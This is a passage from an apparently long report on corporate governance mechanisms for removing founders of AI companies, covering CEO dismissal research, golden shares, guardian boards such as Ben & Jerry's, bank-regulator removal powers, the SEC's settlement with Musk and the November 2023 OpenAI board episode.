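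To separate the effect of replacing a founder from the problems that may have led to it, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. When a state makes these agreements easier to enforce, a startup has more trouble hiring an experienced manager from another company, so it is less likely to replace its founder. Fourteen states changed their rules during the study period, some making enforcement easier and others making it harder, for reasons unrelated to whether a particular startup was failing. Using only the variation in replacement that came from these changes, Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder made a stock-market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The effect was larger when the founder held a top executive job than when the founder held a lower role.

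The method is imperfect because non-compete laws can affect startups in other ways, such as by making it harder to hire engineers. The result also applies mainly to cases where the decision to replace the founder depended on finding a good successor. When a member of the founding team dies early, the startup tends to be smaller and less productive afterwards, and is less likely to survive. Investors who choose to replace a founder, by contrast, can wait until they have someone better.

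Replacement seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether, though almost 40% of replaced founders appear to have stayed. This supports asking a founder to agree in advance to resign from the board if she loses the chief executive's job. But Ewens and Marx also mention the risk that staff loyal to a founder will leave with her.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Studies that classify departures from news reports usually find that boards of listed companies openly dismiss about 2% to 3% of chief executives each year. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a model to explain why boards are so reluctant. In the model, directors learn about a chief executive's ability from the company's results and dismiss him when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Taylor could match the real dismissal rate only by assuming that the average board acts as if replacing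 the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Such a board would keep its chief executive even if it expected a better one to add $150 million.

Taylor attributes most of this cost to entrenchment and estimates that eliminating it would raise shareholder value by 3%, if nothing else changed. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) describes entrenchment costs as ones that directors feel but shareholders don't, such as the loss of a personal relationship with the chief executive. Directors of an AI company might feel these costs strongly if the founder chose them or has worked with them for years.

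Taylor inferred the cost rather than observing it, so his estimate also includes anything else that makes boards cautious but that his model leaves out. He also points out that shareholders might accept a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive. Kim and colleagues make a similar argument about founders.

Boards may also dismiss more CEOs than the count of open dismissals suggests. Companies don't have to give the real reason for a departure, and both sides usually prefer to call it voluntary. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022) finds that company announcements use phrases such as "stepped down" and "retired" for very different kinds of departures. Only a few terms, such as "terminated", clearly indicate a dismissal.

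Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoided the problem by not trying to classify departures at all. They looked at 2,977 American companies between 1993 and 2011 and compared how often chief executives left after good and bad stock returns. In the best-performing tenth of cases, 7.7% left in a given year, presumably for reasons such as age or health. In the worst tenth, 18.7% did. Allowing for people who would have left for both reasons, poor performance led to a departure in

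(18.7 − 7.7) / (100 − 7.7) ≈ 12%

of the worst cases. Averaged over all companies, the figure was 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best companies, put it at 55%. By the conventional classification, boards forced out only 2.8% of chief executives a year. Some of the extra departures may have been people who gave up without any pressure from the board, so the higher figures aren't a count of dismissals.

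More recent figures also suggest that boards have become less patient. The data firm exechange scores each departure by how likely the company is to have pushed the chief executive out. Its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* gives high scores to about a third of departures between 2017 and 2025. The proportion rose from 18.7% in 2017 to 36.8% in 2018, which exechange attributes partly to stricter attitudes to misconduct after the MeToo movement. If so, changes in public expectations can make boards more willing to dismiss people for reasons other than profit. The scores are still judgments about what happened in private.

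### Whether founders are harder to remove

In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies than at other companies, even though voting control should make a founder harder to remove. They examined 3,290 companies that listed in the United States between 2000 and 2025, and chief executives at the dual-class companies were more likely to be founders. Adams and Ferreira also reviewed the research on whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value, and consider it inconclusive.

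Their comparison is descriptive, and length of service doesn't show who decided to end it. A founder with 60% of the votes who chooses to retire after eight years looks the same in the data as a chief executive whose board dismisses him after eight years, even though only the second could be removed against his will.

Adams and Ferreira also discuss theories in which dual-class shares make it easier to replace a controller, because a buyer needs fewer shares to take over. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and its founder, who knows more about its value than any buyer, insists on $10 a share too much. If a buyer needs 50 million shares for control, the excess adds $500 million to the price. If 9.1 million ten-vote shares are enough, it adds only $91 million, so the sale is more likely to go through. The effect would be much weaker at companies where the extra votes disappear when the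 founder sells. It also depends on the founder wanting to sell, so it wouldn't help an overseer who needed to dismiss her.

Some founders leave under pressure even though they could outvote everyone else. Aran and Pollman (2023), in *Ousted*, collected cases in which falling share prices, legal trouble, or anger among staff and the public persuaded a controlling founder to resign. They argue that fighting to stay can cost a founder more than leaving, because the fight would damage a company whose stock she owns. They don't know how often such resignations happen, since cases where a founder resisted successfully attract less attention. They also note that some founders later return.

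Jenter and Lewellen's results for founders are the most relevant to an AI company. Founders were less likely than other chief executives to be openly forced out, but they left after poor performance about as often. They were much less likely to leave for reasons unrelated to performance. This may be because founders rarely want to retire while things are going well. Another possible reason, which Jenter and Lewellen suggest, is that boards find it difficult to force founders out for anything except a poor share price.

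Jenter and Lewellen also studied what happened after corporate misconduct, campaigns by activist investors and sales by large shareholders. After these events, chief executives became more likely to leave poorly performing companies, but the study found no increase in departures unrelated to performance. A board worried about a dangerous AI product might have to dismiss a founder while revenue was growing quickly and the share price was at a record high. Boards at ordinary companies have seldom had to do that, so their dismissal rates may overstate how willing an AI company's directors would be to remove a founder.

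## Golden shares, guardian boards and regulators with power to remove

Ordinary boards mostly dismiss chief executives over poor results. A founder who wants to be removable for other reasons, such as recklessness with a dangerous technology, might look for an overseer with no investment to protect. Governments have played this role through special shares and regulation. A few companies have set up guardian bodies, boards, trusts or foundations that protect a mission without owning the company in the usual way. Many of these overseers can stop a sale or a change of purpose, but few can dismiss the person in charge.

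### What a golden share can do

A golden share has little or no economic value, but it lets its holder veto specified decisions or appoint people to specified posts. Whether it makes a founder removable depends on which decisions the holder can veto, whether the holder can appoint or remove people, and when the share expires.

The British government popularised golden shares in the 1980s, when it sold state-owned companies and often kept a single share worth £1. The share typically protected a rule that nobody else could own more than 15% of the company. At British Telecom it also let the government appoint two directors, too few to control the board. At the defence company BAE Systems, the government still holds a share protecting the rule that the chief executive and most directors must be British. Ministers can therefore prevent a foreigner from becoming chief executive, but they can't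 dismiss a British one whose decisions they dislike.

A few golden shares went further. If a bidder tried to take control of Britoil, an oil company, the government's golden share gave it enough votes to outvote everyone else, so ministers could have chosen the board. BP launched a bid in December 1987. The government at first indicated that it would use its votes, but within about two months it let BP take over in return for promises about investment and jobs in Scotland.

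The holder of a golden share can also give it up early. Jaguar's golden share was due to protect the carmaker from takeover until the end of 1990, but in October 1989 the government announced that it would waive the protection, and Ford bought the company. So if a founder offers a golden share as proof that she will stay removable, people have to trust the share's holder as well as its terms.

In Europe, the law also limits what governments can do with these shares. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA. The share protected a 15% ownership limit and required the government's consent before BAA sold certain airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules, but the court held that they restricted the free movement of capital. In 2007 the court ruled against a German law on Volkswagen. Among other things, the law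 let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the company's supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses its managers.

Belgium won its case in 2002. Its government could oppose certain decisions about gas pipelines and other strategic assets, but only after the companies had made them, within short deadlines and subject to court review. A European government that wanted the power to dismiss the head of an AI company would probably need similar limits and a convincing public-security reason. These rulings concern state powers and wouldn't normally prevent a founder from voluntarily giving a charity a golden share.

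### U.S. Steel and the small veto shares

The best-known recent example is American. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received one share that pays no dividend. The company needs the president's consent to:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or move its legal home abroad
- cut or delay the investment that Nippon promised
- move production or jobs out of the country
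- close or idle certain plants before agreed dates
- make certain acquisitions

The government can also appoint one independent director, and a related agreement requires the chief executive and a majority of the board to be US citizens. The charter gives these rights to Donald Trump while he is president and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Within months, in September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the commerce secretary reportedly told its chief executive that Trump would invoke the golden share. This shows the government is willing to use its veto, but the one director it appoints can't dismiss the chief executive alone.

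China has used small stakes in a similar way. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The seat gives the state information and influence at a leading AI developer, but its director needs the support of at least one other director to win a vote.

Private companies use golden shares too. In steward-owned companies, people who work in the business hold most of the votes and can't sell them for personal profit. To protect this arrangement, an outside foundation often holds a share with about 1% of the votes and a veto over any sale of the company or change to these rules. The Purpose Foundation has held one at Ecosia, a Berlin search-engine company, since 2018. It can stop Ecosia's managers from selling the company, but it can't dismiss them for running it badly.

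| Company and holder | Main veto | Directors the holder appoints | Can the holder dismiss the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Telecom, UK government (until 1997) | Changes to the 15% ownership limit | Two | No |
| BAE Systems, UK government | Changes to nationality and foreign-ownership rules | None | No |
| U.S. Steel, US government | Moves, closures and investment cuts | One | No |
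| Ecosia, Purpose Foundation | Sale of the company | None | No |

A golden share doesn't have to work this way. The model clause described earlier also creates a golden share, a single share whose holder can elect most of the board and dismiss the founder directly. Few companies or governments have wanted one like it, because most golden shares were meant to prevent unwanted owners from taking control of a company. A veto over sales can even help a founder stay in office by blocking a buyer who might replace her.

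### Reuters and the waiver

Reuters, the news agency, gave its guardians unusually strong powers. In 1941 the newspaper owners who controlled it agreed on principles, including that no one interest, group or faction should ever control Reuters. When the company listed on the stock market in 1984, it gave a single share to a new body, the Reuters Founders Share Company, whose trustees were to defend the principles.

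The company's rules barred anyone from holding 15% or more of its shares. If anyone tried to gain control of 30% of the votes, the trustees could issue a notice that gave their single share enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution. English law lets shareholders remove directors by a simple majority, so the trustees could in principle have replaced the board at such a time. At other times they had no power over the chief executive's job.

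In May 2007, the Canadian information company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, controlled Thomson and would own about 53% of the merged business. The trustees existed to prevent this kind of ownership, but they waived the limit for Woodbridge, and the deal closed in April 2008. The trustees' chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters became too weak to survive on its own.

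In return for the trustees' approval, Woodbridge promised to support the principles, which the merged company extended to its whole business, and a successor body still holds a founders share in Thomson Reuters. The trustees had the legal power to refuse but didn't want to use it. They may well have been right that a larger company would protect the newsroom better, but Reuters was profitable at the time, so they were acting on a forecast rather than responding to an emergency.

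If the guardians of an AI company want to dismiss its founder, she could similarly argue that the company will lose its staff, funding or lead without her, and that a failed company protects nobody. The guardians can't easily tell whether she is right, and they know people will blame them if they dismiss her and the company collapses.

### Ben & Jerry's

The independent directors who acted as guardians at Ben & Jerry's fought publicly with its owner, Unilever, for years. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the Vermont ice cream maker in 2000 and became its only shareholder. It agreed to an eleven-member board with nine seats reserved for independent directors, who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could have one of them removed. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the arrangement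 and what became of it. Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

The independent board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and it appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two board members. The board therefore could not choose the chief executive or protect them from dismissal. It later accused Unilever of ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism, but Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily.

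For two decades the two sides settled their differences in private. When the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, for instance, the board objected and, by its own account, Unilever agreed to keep the plant open. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, who answered to Unilever, included a promise of continued sales in Israel in the announcement, though the independent directors had wanted no such promise.

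After the independent board set out to end sales in the West Bank, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so he no longer needed the board's permission to sell there. The board sued to stop the transfer, but in August a judge refused to block it because the board hadn't shown irreparable harm, Just Food reported.

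In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $2.5 million in each of the next two years to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and censoring its statements about Gaza.

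In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, and the guardians lost their seats soon afterwards. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. It also required directors to sign its code of business integrity, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Although the guardians had the sole right to remove one another, Magnum got rid of them by changing the rules on who could serve.

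The former directors challenged the changes in court. In March 2026 the charitable foundation that Ben & Jerry's had long funded won permission to join the case, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reported that the defendants argued the independent board had no right to bring many of its claims and the parent company had ultimate authority. Some of Magnum's shareholders had asked how it would keep the board independent.

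On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He found that the merger agreement didn't let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes him describing the board's powers as "limited and outlined exhaustively". Castel acknowledged that this reading was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board. He allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules and to continue their claims over missed payments.

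Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen called the appointments improper, while the company said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have worked on issues such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may take the mission seriously, but knowing how their predecessors lost their seats may make them less willing to challenge the company.

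Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported in September that Magnum had accused Mittal of fostering a toxic culture. She had already sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, saying they had vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

The most useful lessons for designing a guardian body are that its governing documents must expressly let it sue in its own name and must stop the owner from changing the qualifications for membership without its consent. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's also had authority over the company's mission but not over the chief executive, whose staff ran the website and negotiated the contracts. When the two sides disagreed, the owner could usually act first and leave the guardians to complain afterwards.

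### DeepMind's attempt to win independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google agreed, but the founders sold the company before the board existed. Neither company ever published a list of the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015.

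DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking a stronger arrangement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff that they planned to separate from Google. Google ended the talks in the spring of 2021. Instead, a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

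DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. The founders could have threatened to leave, but Google owned the company, its research and the computers that ran it. They had the most leverage before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. They might have made the sale conditional on creating a body with a written power over the board, but they accepted a promise of a body with few defined powers.

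Independence might have made Hassabis harder to remove. His superiors at Alphabet can already dismiss him, and a separate board that he had helped design could have protected him from them. He and his colleagues wanted to limit Google's control of the technology, which is different from making its developers accountable. Their plan might have done both, depending on who chose the new board, but the founders never reached an agreement that publicly settled this.

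### Should investors be able to dismiss the guardians?

Fried and Reiter call the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer only to themselves. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined such guardians with investors whose interests could sharply conflict with the mission.

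Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little because they depend on investors, founders and staff for the company's survival. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can measure profit and reward directors for it, but nobody can write a similar incentive for benefiting humanity. Guardians who answer to nobody may therefore pursue their own interpretation of the mission and harm both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think it happened at Ben & Jerry's and again at OpenAI in 2023.

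Their remedy is a termination mechanism, or "kill switch", that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Anthropic's trust has one. The switch could restrain guardians even if investors never use it, because guardians who know about it would probably avoid provoking investors. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that guardians could still push a company in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

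The Ben & Jerry's case supports only part of this argument. The company's guardians did frustrate their own aim, but mainly because Unilever could sell the Israeli business without their consent. A board with fuller powers might have ended the sales, at a higher cost to Unilever. It is also uncertain how much the episode actually cost Unilever. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the announcement, but acknowledge that it published disappointing results at about the same time. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement more than a year later, after a failed attempt to buy a large health business and the arrival of an activist investor.

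The sample is also very small, as Fried and Reiter recognise. They say a guardian arrangement might work indefinitely, and they don't claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians had less freedom. They focus mostly on the risks to investors, but a member of the public might accept a large loss to investors if it prevented a serious accident.

The main objection to a termination mechanism is that it can make the promise it accompanies meaningless. Guardians matter most when the mission would cost investors a lot of money, which is also when investors have the strongest reason to dismiss them. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) presents this as the mechanism's downside, and Gioino writes that Anthropic's mechanism may make its guardians irrelevant under real pressure. Fried and Reiter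 concede that the mechanism weakens guardians and makes them more likely to do too little.

They reply that investors probably wouldn't use the switch if humanity were truly in danger, because most of them would agree with the guardians or would fear public anger and government intervention. This is plausible if the danger is obvious. But the founder may say a product is safe while the guardians disagree and the evidence is incomplete. Investors would then have to decide a question that the company gave to the guardians because it didn't trust investors with it.

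A switch can also come under the founder's influence. Suppose a trust can dismiss her, and holders of a fraction *T* of all the votes can abolish the trust. If she holds a fraction *f*, the share of the other votes she needs is

(*T* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

| Founder's share of the votes | Support she needs from other holders if abolition takes 75% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 40% | 58% |
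| 60% | 38% |

If abolishing the trust takes 75% of the votes, a founder with 60% could do it with well under half of the remaining votes, and she would be most likely to try when the trust was about to dismiss her. A high threshold can also protect her. If she holds more than 25% and the trustees are her friends, investors can't abolish the trust without her, however badly she and the trustees behave.

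Companies could reduce these problems and still leave investors a remedy for guardians who behave unreasonably. The vote to abolish the trust could exclude shares held by the founder, her relatives and her employees. Abolition could take effect a year after the vote, so that the company would have time to adjust to a dismissal made in the meantime. Investors could also have the power to replace individual trustees but not to abolish the trust, with an independent body choosing the replacements. Each change would make the investors' power less useful to a founder who wants her job back.

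Fried and Reiter expect few companies to install guardians without a switch. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two prominent researchers who left OpenAI to start their own companies, didn't adopt guardians at all. A guarded company's restraint may also do the public little good if competitors without guardians take up every profitable project it refuses. But that argument applies to any voluntary safety measure, and it doesn't show that a founder should be harder to dismiss.

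### Guardians that do dismiss people

Some foundations and trusts have enough votes to remove a company's leaders and are willing to use them. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school for children from poor families, has roughly 80% of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate company. In 2007 it replaced most of the company's board soon after the chief executive announced his retirement.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker. In May 2025, after the share price had more than halved from its peak, the company and the foundation agreed that chief executive Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would leave. That autumn the foundation demanded a faster overhaul of the board. The chair and six other directors gave up their seats, and the foundation's chair replaced the company's chair.

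These removals held because nobody else had the votes to undo them. But the guardians acted because of falling profits or a weak share price, as an ordinary large investor would. Fried and Reiter point out that both guardians need their companies to make money, Hershey's to fund the school and Novo Nordisk's to fund medical research and other good causes. The two cases show that a body without ordinary owners can be willing to dismiss people, at least when the company is doing badly.

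### When the state removes a manager

Bank regulators can remove a manager without owning any shares. Under section 1818(e) of Title 12 of the US Code, a federal banking agency can order an officer or director to leave a bank if it proves three things:

1. Misconduct: the person broke a law or an order, engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a duty to the bank.
2. Effect: the bank lost or will probably lose money, depositors' interests suffered or might have, or the person gained from the misconduct.
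3. Culpability: the person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The agency first serves notice of the charges, and the accused can have a hearing before an administrative judge. The agency's leaders then make the final decision, which a federal appeals court can review. If the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, the agency can suspend the person immediately, and he has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension. Removal normally bars him from the rest of the banking industry, and knowingly violating the order is a crime.

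This power does well on most of the four questions. The bank's shareholders can't reverse the order, however many votes the removed person has, and he can't amend the statute. The weak point is the regulator's willingness to use the power. John Stumpf resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2016, after the bank admitted that staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. His regulator announced his lifetime ban in January 2020, more than three years later. Agencies often use the power to keep people from coming back after their employers have let them go.

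The grounds for removing a bank's managers are narrower than a founder's critics might want, but broader than "cause" in Delaware law, because even an honest manager can lose his job if he keeps taking risks that threaten the bank. A similar rule for AI could cover a founder who repeatedly ignored serious warnings, even if she believed she was right.

Courts can also ban people from running companies. In Britain, a court can disqualify an unfit director of an insolvent company for two to fifteen years. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a court to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company if they committed securities fraud and their conduct shows they are unfit. The American ban applies only to people who deceived investors, so it wouldn't apply to a founder who told them the truth about a reckless plan.

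The SEC's 2018 settlement with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, shows how far these bans reach. She accepted a ten-year ban from leading public companies, but Theranos was private, so she stayed on as chief executive until prosecutors charged her with fraud three months later. The settlement also required her to convert her supervoting shares into ordinary ones, which her own board could not have forced her to do. The conversion ended her voting control and made her removable.

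### How Musk lost Tesla's chair

The closest a regulator has come to removing the head of a company with a major AI programme was at Tesla. On 7 August 2018 Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". On 27 September, just after he reportedly turned down a milder settlement, the SEC sued him, alleging that he had misled investors, and asked the court to bar him from leading any public company. Tesla's shares fell by about 14% the next day, and he settled on 29 September.

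Musk gave up the chair of Tesla's board for at least three years, without admitting or denying the allegations. He and the company each paid $20 million. Tesla also had to add two independent directors and review his public statements about the company in advance. Robyn Denholm, already an independent director, became chair that November.

Musk stayed out of the chairman's role for the required period, but he remained chief executive, kept his board seat and held on to roughly a fifth of the shares, so the removal did little to change who ran Tesla. He soon fought the SEC over whether he was following the agreement's rules on his posts, and later asked the courts to cancel the agreement, but they refused.

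Facing a possible ban from running public companies, Elon Musk agreed within two days to step down as Tesla's chairman, which Tesla's board had shown no sign of seeking. But the SEC let him stay on as chief executive rather than go to trial to remove him from all his posts, probably in part because Tesla's shareholders would have suffered if he had left. A regulator of AI companies would face the same problem if investors and customers regarded the founder as irreplaceable.

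### No removal power in the main AI laws

The main AI laws in the United States and Europe don't let regulators remove a company's executives or order the company to replace them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and they rely on financial penalties for enforcement. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict the model or take it off the market.

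The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems for government testing. A company that deployed one without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill applies to companies and their systems, and it has no procedure for removing the people in charge.

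China's data law comes closer to giving regulators the power to remove an AI founder. The country's 2023 rules for generative AI services refer many violations to existing statutes, including the Personal Information Protection Law. In serious cases, that law lets regulators bar the managers responsible from serving as directors or senior managers for a period. The power covers only the misuse of personal data, so regulators couldn't use it against a founder whose model was dangerous for some other reason.

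Caputo, who proposed independent safety teams inside AI companies, thinks outside regulation would be necessary even if companies adopted them. Such regulation could include a removal power modelled on the banking statute. Legislators would have to replace financial loss with some measure of danger to the public, and the agency would need enough expertise to prove its case against a well-funded company. Until then, a regulator's best chance of removing a founder may be to negotiate the founder's departure, as the SEC did with Musk. An authority that can take a company's most profitable model off the market has leverage, although the founder may prefer to change the model rather than leave.

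## How staff, investors and suppliers reverse or force a removal

A founder's job also depends on people who have no legal power over it. Staff can threaten to leave, investors can withhold money the company needs, and a supplier can take the founder's side. At OpenAI in November 2023, staff and a supplier helped reverse a dismissal that the board had the power to make. At Uber in 2017 and WeWork in 2019, investors forced out founders they couldn't outvote.

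### Five days at OpenAI

The board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Its six members were Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Four signatures were enough under the nonprofit's rules.

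The board announced Altman's removal on Friday. It said it had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no examples. Brockman, who had lost his board seat, resigned from the company the same day, and three senior researchers also quit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

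By Saturday, investors and staff were pressing the directors to take Altman back, and Fan and Nguyen cite reports that the board was willing. Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary in case the talks failed. According to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, Nadella forwarded Altman a message that day from Microsoft's top lawyer, who had the papers ready to file. That weekend OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever later testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more open to it, and that it soon failed over practical obstacles Anthropic had raised. He didn't know which side had suggested it.

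On Sunday the argument turned to who would sit on the board if Altman returned. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree to one arrangement, which Altman and Nadella had told him wouldn't work. Altman also offered to walk away if that would help. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

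On Monday employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too, four days after putting his name to Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2026) reported that he later testified he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

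Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In messages to staff later that month, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that the directors would commission an independent review. Altman wrote that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee or customer.

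The dismissal did keep Altman off the new board for a few months. The directors gave him a seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished its review. But he and Microsoft had discussed who should oversee him. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two possible directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board that March. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it.

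### What the directors knew and how they prepared

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that a breakdown in trust caused Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. The two directors who supervised the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI didn't publish the full report.

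Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift towards profit made much more of the evidence public. The main document was a 52-page memo Sutskever wrote at the independent directors' request. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

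Sutskever, who gave his deposition in October 2025, had checked very little of this. For example, he accused Altman of misreporting to Murati what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. He had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had named other people the directors might want to interview, but didn't know whether anyone had spoken to them. He said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". When he testified, he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to play down the case against Altman.

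The independent directors had their own complaints. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. These complaints are compatible with WilmerHale's finding about safety, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive over what he says about safety reviews without believing a particular product is dangerous.

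Murati's testimony supported part of the directors' case. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said her complaints were entirely about management. The directors had therefore just made a firsthand witness chief executive without securing her public support. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati said she didn't want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and never told her team how much her complaints had contributed to it.

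Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until several departures left a board whose majority wasn't "obviously friendly" with Altman. He still called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

### Why the dismissal failed

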